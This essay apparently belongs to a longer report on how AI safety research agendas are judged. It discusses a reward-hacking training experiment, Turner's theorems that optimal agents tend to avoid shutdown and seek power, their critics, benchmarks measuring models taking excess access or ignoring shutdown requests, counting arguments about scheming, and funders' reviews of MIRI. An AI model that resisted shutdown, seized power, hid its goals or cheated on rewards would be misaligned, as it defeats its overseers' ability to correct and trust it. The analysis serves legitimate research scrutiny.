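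People also disagreed about whether the design was new. A commenter pointed out that earlier experiments had produced bad behaviour despite perfect labels. On the Alignment Forum's copy of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, someone asked whether those experiments had all tested models on data that differed from the training data. The answer was that they had, but so had this experiment, because the researchers filtered out cheating during training but not during testing.

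The most useful objection distinguished a model's written reasoning from its internal computation. Training on written reasoning clearly makes similar reasoning more likely. Turner's older claim was that reward strengthens the internal computation that caused an action. But the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely, which might involve a different computation from the one that produced them. The objector still thought Turner's claim was probably true to a large extent, but the experiment mainly tested the claim about written reasoning. Several commenters suggested training on the answers alone to help separate the two claims, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable.

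None of this tests whether a model has several values that depend on context. Another proposal in the thread comes closer to testing one of shard theory's distinctive claims, that early experiences have a lasting effect on what an agent values. After the training that encouraged cheating, researchers would run ordinary reinforcement learning, again discarding every answer that cheated, and check whether the model still tended to cheat.

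## The power-seeking theorems and how papers cite them

Before shard theory, from 2019 to 2022, Turner tried to prove theorems about a very different kind of AI, agents that perfectly maximise a single reward. This work produced probably the best-known mathematical argument that advanced AI would seek power and avoid being shut down. Turner now worries that the argument misleads people about what trained AI will do, but papers still cite it.

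### The informal thesis

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources unless someone designed it very carefully. Nobody would have to program these behaviours in, because they would help the robot win. For example, it can't win games while it is switched off.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

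The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the thesis contains two claims, that power would help with many goals and that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help most people get what they want, but most would not rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

### A definition of power

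In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the thesis. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2021. The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns more reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

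Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write *V*(*s*) for the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) for the reward it gets just for being there. Then

power of *s* = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)] over many reward functions

They subtracted *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

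Suppose a robot has two actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a hall with doors to three rooms, and it must choose one room and stay there. Every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, its future reward depends on a single random number, which averages 1/2, so being off has a power of 1/2. From the hall it can choose the best of three random numbers, which averages 3/4, so the hall has a power of 3/4.

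Suppose also that the robot maximizes its average reward in the long run, so its brief time in the hall doesn't matter. Each of the four possible final outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is only one of them, so going to the hall is optimal three times in four. If the robot instead maximized only its reward at the next step, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for being in the hall, and each would be better half the time.

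### Swapping the rewards

Developers do not choose rewards at random, so an argument that needed random rewards would be of limited interest. Turner and colleagues found a more general argument that can start from any reward function. For example, a robot that gets 10 for being off and 4, 2 and 1 for the three rooms shuts itself down. If we swap the rewards for being off and for the first room, the robot goes to the hall instead.

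The same swap works on every reward function that favours shutdown, and it never turns two of them into the same function. So among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the hall as favour shutdown. In this example there are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the final outcomes, and only six give the reward of 10 to shutdown.

The paper uses "most reward functions" in this sense throughout. The general theorem guarantees only that the action with fewer options can't win such a vote, and the three-to-one majority comes from the details of the example. Turner and colleagues asked whether having more possible swaps makes the tendency stronger, but left the question for future work.

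"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the theorem to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one "game over" screen forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. So for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward avoids dying immediately, even though most of these functions do not resemble the game's real scoring system.

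### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes an optimal policy in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises average reward, and that being off is a single state it can never leave. Even then, an optimal agent does not always go where it has more power. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

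Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that counting every assignment of rewards equally ignores developers' efforts to choose good ones. They stated that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. In bolder parts of their discussion, they wrote that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, which fits the theorem as long as its assumptions hold. They also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. This goes beyond what they proved, and they admitted that they did not yet understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others.

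The theorem also does not show which goals training produces. Developers train a network using a reward function they choose, and the network may or may not end up trying to maximise that reward. Because the theorem is a mathematical result, it would still be true if no trained AI ever resisted being shut down, so it does little to raise the probability that real systems will resist. It becomes much more informative when combined with evidence that training leaves an AI's goals close to random, but that evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

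### Turner's second thoughts

In October 2024 Turner wrote that he was proud of this work (his thesis contains 281 theorems) but thought it wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal. He argues that in practice reward mainly controls how strongly each training example changes the network, as in the policy gradient formula in the previous section. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that people would stop thinking optimal policies were relevant to forecasting what reinforcement learning produces. Elsewhere he wrote that the idea of AI as a reward maximiser had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He has added disclaimers to the paper.

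He has also criticised a similar counting argument about scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its developers. The argument is that many more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner's counterexample was a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems would get most of the others wrong, yet real networks learn to add, so training does not choose at random from everything that fits the data. In a footnote, Turner called himself something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them.

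The example shows that we can't predict the result of training just by counting possibilities. It does not show that trained AI will allow itself to be shut down, and Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy.

The second paper was a 2022 follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, one of Turner's co-authors on the first. It does not require an optimal policy, a finite number of options or full observation. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the important property is retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. The theorems cover agents that settle for a good enough outcome, agents that choose the best of a few random plans, and even agents that try to do as badly as possible.

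The robot shows why if it looks at only two of the four outcomes, chosen at random, and picks the better one. Shutdown is one of the two half the time and the better one in half of those cases, so the robot avoids shutdown three times in four. The perfect maximiser and a robot that seeks the lowest reward avoid it equally often. The result is therefore much more general, but the three in four comes from averaging over goals and not from the robot's intelligence.

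When Turner introduced the follow-up, he thought it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training, unlike the first paper. But Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that it still describes tendencies across many possible goals, not facts about any particular agent. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theory to learned goals, arguing that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This comes closer to real training, but Clark notes that the argument assumes the agent has learned such a goal and treats all the possible goals together.

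### The philosophers' objections

Thorstad had already examined the theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and the 2026 paper makes three objections. The first is that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument that AI threatens humanity's survival requires that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems are about power-seeking in Turner's sense, which means keeping options open, and an agent can do that because it wants to save the whales.

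Second, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can't leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the robot example, if shutting down led to a choice of nine permanent off states, the best of the twelve outcomes would be an off state three times in four, which would reverse the original conclusion. A defender could accept this, but it would follow that developers could make AI safe by building a Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a clever agent would regard all the off states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the counting that produced the original result.

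This is a strong objection to treating the proportion of reward functions as a probability, because that proportion depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. The objection matters less if we have good reason to think the agent would care about differences between the rooms but not between the off states.

Third, Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference, however many ways there are to harm her. Thorstad expects the same of a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training. To support a related claim, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. This is little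 evidence, because the model was very likely to refuse whether or not it would behave well with real power. The objection does show that the theorem needs a premise about training, but people mainly disagree about whether training reliably gives AI good values.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires unchanged. Clark adds that Gallow finds a bias towards having more choices later, but not one towards survival. Gallow thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent would act to promote its own survival. Because survival is the part of the thesis most relevant to shutdown, the choice of formal model matters.

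Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. Tarsney replaces Turner's rewards at each step with any ranking of final outcomes an agent might have, and concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains "at least an element of truth". But without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options would give it more power, so the thesis may not predict much. It predicts more about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that lets an agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every other option, whatever the agent's goal.

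Tarsney does not claim to have shown that advanced AI would be catastrophic. That would also require showing that developers can't reliably train out the tendency to seek power, and Tarsney is unsure whether training it out will be hard.

### Five works that cite the theorem

Tarsney, Clark and Thorstad all discuss the theorem at some length. Two recent papers that test AI models mention it only in passing. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures whether models take more access than they need when they manage a computer system. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether AI agents stop working when someone tells them to. The table compares what the five works use the theorem for with what it proves.

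| Work | Claim attached to the theorem | Does the theorem support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | It is the closest earlier attempt to formalise power as a convergent goal, but makes specific assumptions about goals and decisions | Yes |
| Clark | Under certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power | Yes |
| Thorstad | Options tend to be valuable across rearranged rewards, but this does not show that AI will disempower humanity | Yes |
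| Biyani and colleagues | Agents may resist shutdown | Yes, but only for idealised agents |
| Azarm and colleagues | Sufficiently capable systems with goals will naturally seek power to accomplish any goal | No |

Azarm and colleagues replace "most reward functions" with "any goal", and optimal policies with capable systems. The robot that gets a reward of 10 for being off is a counterexample to the claim about "any goal". Even Bostrom's informal thesis applied only to a wide range of goals. Azarm and colleagues therefore cite the theorem in support of a claim stronger than the one it was meant to formalise.

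Their experiment does not depend on this sentence. They tested seven leading models on 2,800 tasks and estimated that each model sought power between 0% and about 5% of the time. These low rates neither support nor refute the theorem, because it does not predict that every capable system with a goal would seek power. If it did, the rates would count against it, unless the models were not capable or goal-directed enough.

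Biyani and colleagues are more careful and write only that prior theory suggests agents "may resist shutdown". They cite eight works, including both of Turner's papers and one by Krakovna and Kramár. Thorstad notes that Turner's second paper and Krakovna and Kramár's build on Turner's original model, so the eight works are not eight independent reasons to expect resistance. The list also leaves out Gallow, who did not find a bias towards survival. This is normal for an introduction, but it makes the number of citations a poor guide to how strong the case is.

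Clark is the most careful and tells readers to note that the theorem says "most". Clark's main argument doesn't need the theorem, though a citation count would still include the paper. The argument starts from the observation that an agent is less likely to achieve its goal if people can override that goal and the agent expects nothing useful from being corrected. Clark cites the theorem only to support the view that incentives to avoid being overridden are common.

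Even careful writers make citation mistakes. Thorstad twice lists "Turner and Schneider 2020" among the follow-up power-seeking theorems, but that reference is Cody Turner and Schneider's book chapter on merging with AI and radical brain enhancement. The shared surname probably caused the mistake. Alex Turner and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2012 paper as saying that "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, but that wording comes from his 2014 book. Clark, Thorstad and Tarsney all quote the 2012 passage as "many intelligent agents". Neither mistake affects the argument.

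### What researchers know about citations

Five works are too few to estimate how often people misuse the theorem, but research on other fields suggests that such problems are common. Jergas and Baethge pooled studies that compared citations in medical journals with the works they cited. In 2015 they estimated that about 25% of the citations misrepresented their source in some way, and in 2025, with more studies, about 17%. Roughly half of the errors were serious.

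Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) showed how errors like these can add up. Greenberg traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through 242 papers. The belief was that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscles and damages them. Papers with data supporting the belief received the great majority of citations, while papers with data against it were largely ignored. Reviews and other papers with no new data then repeated the belief, and later papers sometimes cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

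The change from "most reward functions" to "any goal" looks like a small example of the last step. But the power-seeking literature is healthier in an important respect than the one Greenberg described, because Clark and Tarsney discuss the critics at length. Turner has also publicly criticised his own work, though readers who follow a citation to an old copy of the paper won't see the disclaimers he added.

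A high citation count is still some evidence that a paper has shaped later work, as Turner's clearly shaped the work of Tarsney and Thorstad. In a survey published in 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues asked researchers in 15 fields how much the works they cited had influenced their papers. For 54% of about 17,000 citations, the researchers reported little or no influence. But citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence.

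The theorem's citation count is much weaker evidence that the paper's central claim is right. Thorstad's criticism, Tarsney's partial defence and a passing mention in a benchmark paper each add one to the count. Someone using the count to judge an agenda would have to read the papers to tell these apart. In this case, they would need to look for evidence about the goals that training produces. Azarm and colleagues and Biyani and colleagues come closest to providing it, because they test real models, but they measure behaviour, and a model can take too much access or ignore a shutdown request for many reasons.

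## How field surveys and funders judge agendas

People who want to know how an agenda is doing but don't have time to read its papers usually rely on a survey of the field or a funder's judgement. Surveys mostly record what a paper is about, while funders have to decide whether the work is good and whether it matters. One funder has published an unusually frank account of how it tried to do this.

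### The Shallow Review

Arb Research, a small research firm, publishes a yearly *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*. The 2025 edition sorts about 800 links, mostly papers and blog posts, into roughly 70 agendas. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200. Arb attributes the increase partly to growth in the field and partly to having looked harder.

According to *Methodology*, the team searched arXiv for papers that mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in the title or abstract, then added all papers by about 120 safety researchers and every post on the Alignment Forum. They drafted a list of agendas, starting from the previous year's. A language model filtered out irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the rest, and people then reviewed and reclassified the results by hand. The team also tried having a language model build the list of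 agendas from the papers, but the results weren't very good. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the team asked fifty safety researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

In its 2025 review, Arb grouped work into agendas more by type of solution and less by charismatic leaders. This makes the review easier to search but less useful for assigning credit, because two papers can propose the same type of solution without one influencing the other.

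Each entry in Arb's survey briefly describes an agenda and, in most cases, gives its theory of change, some researchers' names, known critiques, funders and an estimate of how many people work on it. The entry ends with a list of "outputs". Arb does not rank the agendas, but a reader can easily treat a long list of outputs as a record of success.

#### One paper, several agendas

MONA is a Google DeepMind method for training AI on tasks with many steps. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for how promising it looks to an overseer who thinks further ahead, so the AI has little reason to learn a long scheme for gaming the final reward. Arb lists the MONA paper under mild optimisation, which aims to make AI settle for a good enough outcome instead of the best possible one, and under an agenda about using existing models to align later ones. It also lists a post about MONA among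 Google DeepMind's outputs.

Agendas that share a paper can make different claims. An AI trained with MONA still tries to get as much reward as it can, only over a shorter horizon, so MONA's success is weak evidence that settling for good enough makes AI safe. Such overlap is common; for example, Arb lists the sketch of a debate-based safety case under debate, under using models to align models, and under "asymptotic guarantees", which covers proofs that a safety method would work if it had enough data, training and computing power. Arb deliberately lists papers in several places, which helps people find them, but anyone who adds up the outputs will count some papers two or three times.

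The entry on sparse coding, the agenda behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), has 44 outputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the 44, found that SAE probes gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods on 113 datasets. Arb lists Google DeepMind's similar negative results under critiques instead. A third paper, which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, appears in both lists. Calling all of these papers outputs is reasonable because they came from work on sparse coding, but it means that a paper can count against an agenda and still make its list longer.

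#### Invented titles and wrong names

One reader, apparently from the company AE Studio, checked the entry on its work and found that all three outputs had invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", though the links led to real AE Studio papers. The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist, and its web address contained placeholder text. The reader concluded that a language model had made these up and nobody had caught it, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem. Arb had written that it used language models for only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It has since corrected the titles and removed the critique.

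Arb's review still attributes some papers to the wrong people. Arb correctly credits *Unsupervised Elicitation* to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in one entry, but credits it to Haotian Jiang and colleagues in the entry on synthetic data. In that same entry, Arb credits a paper by Nevan Wichers and colleagues to Said Boulite and colleagues. These mistakes don't affect the papers' findings, but they are a good reason to follow the links before using the review to decide who deserves credit.

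Arb is open about most of the review's limits. The team says it has no specialist knowledge of almost any of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The review mostly covers work on problems that are already clear enough to write papers about. Arb warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that they don't matter, and that its coverage of critiques is probably poor. An agenda with few critiques may therefore be one that few people have examined. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the review and also funds many of the agendas in it. This overlap would be a bigger concern if Arb scored the agendas.

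### Classifying 55,794 papers

In 2026, researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The model read each paper's title and abstract, sorted the papers into AI safety and three other classes, and gave each safety paper one of 17 topics.

It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Scalable oversight had 164, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, had 27.

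The two surveys can differ widely on the same agenda. AI control is research on getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it. The classifier found only nine papers on control in eight years of conferences, whereas Arb lists 22 outputs from one year. The classifier's creators acknowledge that much safety research appears in reports, blog posts or papers that nobody submits to these conferences, so a conference count underrates agendas whose researchers publish elsewhere. Arb's count depends on where its team looked.

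The classifier avoids counting a paper under two topics but, like a list of outputs, it doesn't show whether the research succeeded. The title and abstract of an interpretability paper usually make its topic clear, and the classifier records that topic whether the method worked, failed or lost to a simpler one. The researchers wanted to add a score for each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but they found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes contradicted each other.

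Their data on funding and affiliation are more useful for assigning credit. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text they could get, about 600 had a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations or funders they tracked. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, or about 16%. Most of the growth therefore came from people with no visible connection to the organisations that founded the field's agendas. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and those organisations may still have influenced people outside them. But a founder who credits the agenda with the growth in papers would have to show that influence.

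Automated surveys can also miss work that is easy to find. A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team checked an earlier survey of papers from AI companies and found that it left out about half of the team's output for the period it covered. The surveyors had searched for certain keywords in titles and for papers linked from the companies' websites. They declined to add the missing papers because correcting only one company's list would have made the comparison less fair.

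### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge the Agent Foundations agenda, the main research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by having experts read its papers closely. MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical account of how a highly reliable AI should reason, including about itself.

One of MIRI's research problems was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. For example, logic fixes the digit in the trillion-trillionth decimal place of π, but somebody who can't calculate it might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. MIRI wanted a general theory of which probabilities are reasonable in such cases.

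MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each written paper, and eight outside academics also took part in the review. One result, on "logical induction", was not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to one adviser and to Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, who also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff and technical advisers then met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

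Open Philanthropy assessed the relevance of MIRI's agenda separately from MIRI's progress on it. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has driven AI progress since then, which has so far made that scenario more likely. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable.

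On progress, reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper impressed its reviewer, and another got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy described the total output as roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

#### How much the reviews could show

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about MIRI's progress, like success on the easy quiz in the first section, because it was likely either way. But an organisation that had made little progress could have made the same prediction. Open Philanthropy published the prediction and said it knew of no compelling alternative to the reviews.

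Open Philanthropy also had trouble finding judges, because few people knew the subject well and those who did often had an agenda of their own. Three of the four advisers, Christiano, Amodei and Christopher Olah, are better known for amplification, debate and interpretability than for work like MIRI's. Their own agendas could have made them harsh, but Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the problem better. He had also worked with MIRI, which was another reason for choosing papers by newer staff.

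#### Why it paid anyway

Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave it $500,000 for one year. Most of its reasons had little to do with the five results:

- It was unsure of its own technical judgement.
- It thought that MIRI would bring more people, and more varied ideas, into a small field.
- It expected that MIRI's research might improve, partly because some staff had started an agenda based on machine learning.
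- It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.
- It wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy's clearly stated reasons are good ones for supporting an organisation, but they are not evidence for Agent Foundations. The announcement by MIRI (2016) opened by describing the grant as support for studying the questions in its two research agendas, and as the largest MIRI had received. Someone who read only that opening could easily have taken the grant for an endorsement of the mathematics. Open Philanthropy had worried about this, and chose an amount that it felt would signal its attitude accurately.

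### The favourable review of logical induction

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It gave two main reasons. Having made more grants in the field, it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work.

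Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A theorem shows that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept pricing a simple pattern of true statements too low, a trader could exploit it forever, so the algorithm must eventually learn the pattern.

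An expert can check whether the logical induction theorem is correct, new and difficult, and a glowing review from a good judge is evidence that it is impressive mathematics. Whether the theorem helps make AI safe depends on other things, such as whether anyone will build an AI that reasons this way or can use the theorem to understand one that doesn't. Developers do not train language models by running a logical induction algorithm.

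Open Philanthropy said that, on balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. Its review had mainly strengthened the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can justify a grant, since a funder may sensibly pay for a small chance of a very large benefit, but it is a much weaker claim than that the agenda was probably right.

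A single enthusiastic review is weaker evidence the more people the funder asked. If each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of loving a result that will never matter, and a funder asks ten of them, the chance that at least one loves it is about 65%. Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many people it approached, though it had plainly looked for some time.

### Reviewing a theory of change

A theory-of-change review makes explicit the gap between a good result and a safer AI. Funders and research teams conduct these reviews differently, but a careful one has five steps.

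1. Write down each step between the research and a safer outcome.
2. Estimate how likely each step is to succeed, assuming that the earlier ones do.
3. Identify the step that a new result bears on, and revise only that estimate.
4. Ask what would happen without the research, since another method might do the same job.
5. Decide in advance which results, and by what date, would change the decision to continue.

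Arb Research summarises the theory of change for agent foundations, broadly defined to include work outside MIRI. In this theory, researchers reach a rigorous understanding of agents, work out what any aligned AI would need, and then design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. To use the theory in a review, we also need to add a step in which developers adopt the design.

Suppose a reviewer gives a 30% chance that the theory gets far enough, a 20% chance that it then applies to the kind of AI people build, and a 20% chance that developers use it in time. The agenda has a 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2% chance of working as planned. A brilliant theorem might double the first number to 60% and the total to 2.4%. A complete theory would raise the total only to 4%. The advisers' concern about deep learning applied mainly to the second number, which a better theorem does little to change.

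The numbers are invented, and anyone can make an agenda look hopeless by dividing its chain into more steps. Five steps with an 80% chance each give a 33% chance of overall success, but ten give 11%. The calculation also leaves out unplanned benefits. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had already done some good in ways that would have been hard to predict, and counted this in its favour. The exercise is most useful for finding the step that people disagree about. It can also lead researchers to move away from a line of work, as Google DeepMind's team did when it gave SAEs a lower priority.

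#### What happened to the conditions

Open Philanthropy partly carried out the fifth step. In 2016 it said it would probably reassess the grant more thoroughly after two years. To renew it then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or a new kind of positive impact. It added that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

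The three-year grant in 2017 came before that reassessment was due and ran well past it. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant, eventually worth $2.65 million. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it explained that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It did not revisit the conditions from 2016. It gave another $7.7 million in 2020, which brought the four general grants to about $14.6 million.

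The favourable review may have satisfied one of the conditions, if the reviewer argued for the relevance of logical induction as well as its quality. The conditions were also loose enough that "new positive impact along some other dimension" could have justified a renewal, and Open Philanthropy may have had good private reasons. But an outsider can't infer from the growing grants that the evidence for Agent Foundations grew at the same rate, since the funder never said so.

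### MIRI's verdict on its later research

In 2017 MIRI started new research directions, most of which it kept private, and by 2020 these had become its main focus. Nate Soares, its executive director, said the part that most excited him was an attempt to find new foundations, other than the usual methods of training neural networks, for AI that people could align.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Soares didn't know whether to blame how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the project.

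The statement shows the kind of honesty Lakatos asked for from people who keep working on a struggling programme. Few organisations would publish such a statement while still depending on donors. MIRI quoted it again in a 2024 update and said that the organisation should simply abandon any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

The 2020 statement is only slight evidence that the sceptical reviewers of 2016 were right. They had read papers from Agent Foundations, whereas Soares was writing about the failure of a later and mostly secret project. For the same reason, donors could learn little from the 2017 enthusiasm for logical induction about the work that MIRI was turning to that year. Both grants were for the organisation, which was free to change its agenda.

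Some of the older mathematics has lasted. The paper that got very mixed reviews in 2016 was an early draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and a journal published what appears to be a revised version in 2020. MIRI also singled out Kosoy's work with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. That agenda was still active in 2025, when Arb Research estimated that it had the equivalent of three full-time researchers. Its funders included Coefficient Giving, UK AISI and ARIA, a British government research agency. The work has passed academic review and attracted new funders, which is evidence of its quality, but it has not yet shown that the mathematics can make a trained AI safer.

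### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

Some researchers think that asking for a theory of change is a mistake. Ngo argued, in response to Google DeepMind's essay about proxy tasks, that curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths often drive important scientific work, and that focusing on impact steers people away from it. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he said it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it.

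Newton is a selected example, however, because people remember the curious researchers who changed the world and forget the many whose curiosity led nowhere. A funder with a hundred applications from curious people still has to choose among them. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field moved away from this when researchers began to pursue measurable scores. He admitted that explanations like this are easy to construct afterwards.

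His other objection is that people can use a theory of change to justify almost anything. In *What just happened?*, he writes that the future could go in so many ways that researchers can always find one in which their favourite project helps. His main example is the "overhang" argument, that slowing one part of AI progress now lets unused potential build up and causes a faster, more dangerous jump later. According to Ngo, safety researchers used this argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck is always something that nobody in AI safety has yet decided to speed up.

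This is a serious problem for theory-of-change reviews, because the people who know an agenda best also have the most reason to find a flattering story for it. Ngo's remedy, which resembles the fifth step of the review, is for people to state the beliefs that a decision depends on, and then either admit that events have disproved them or publicly say that their reasons have changed. By that standard, MIRI's 2020 statement did fairly well, and better than Open Philanthropy's handling of its conditions.

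#### The defence of incremental work

Ngo also complained that large parts of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment and were looking for small improvements instead. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that many people sincerely believe such work can reduce the risk a lot, and said the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. His examples included AI control, MONA and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He thought any of them could make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could know beforehand that the problem was solved.

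Ngo then narrowed his claim. He had conflated work meant mainly to persuade politicians and companies with practical engineering that makes models safer, and his harshest comments were about the first. He thought that work is reliably good only if it aims at something principled, and that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of AI safety that did. He did not believe that everyone would die unless researchers understood intelligence from first principles. Engineering might well reduce the risk, but he saw relying on it as relying on luck.

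Shah accepted that any group of safety researchers, including those who do the principled science that Ngo favours, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse. He still expected engineering to do substantially more good than harm. They therefore disagree partly about how to act when some harm is possible, and more papers won't settle that part.

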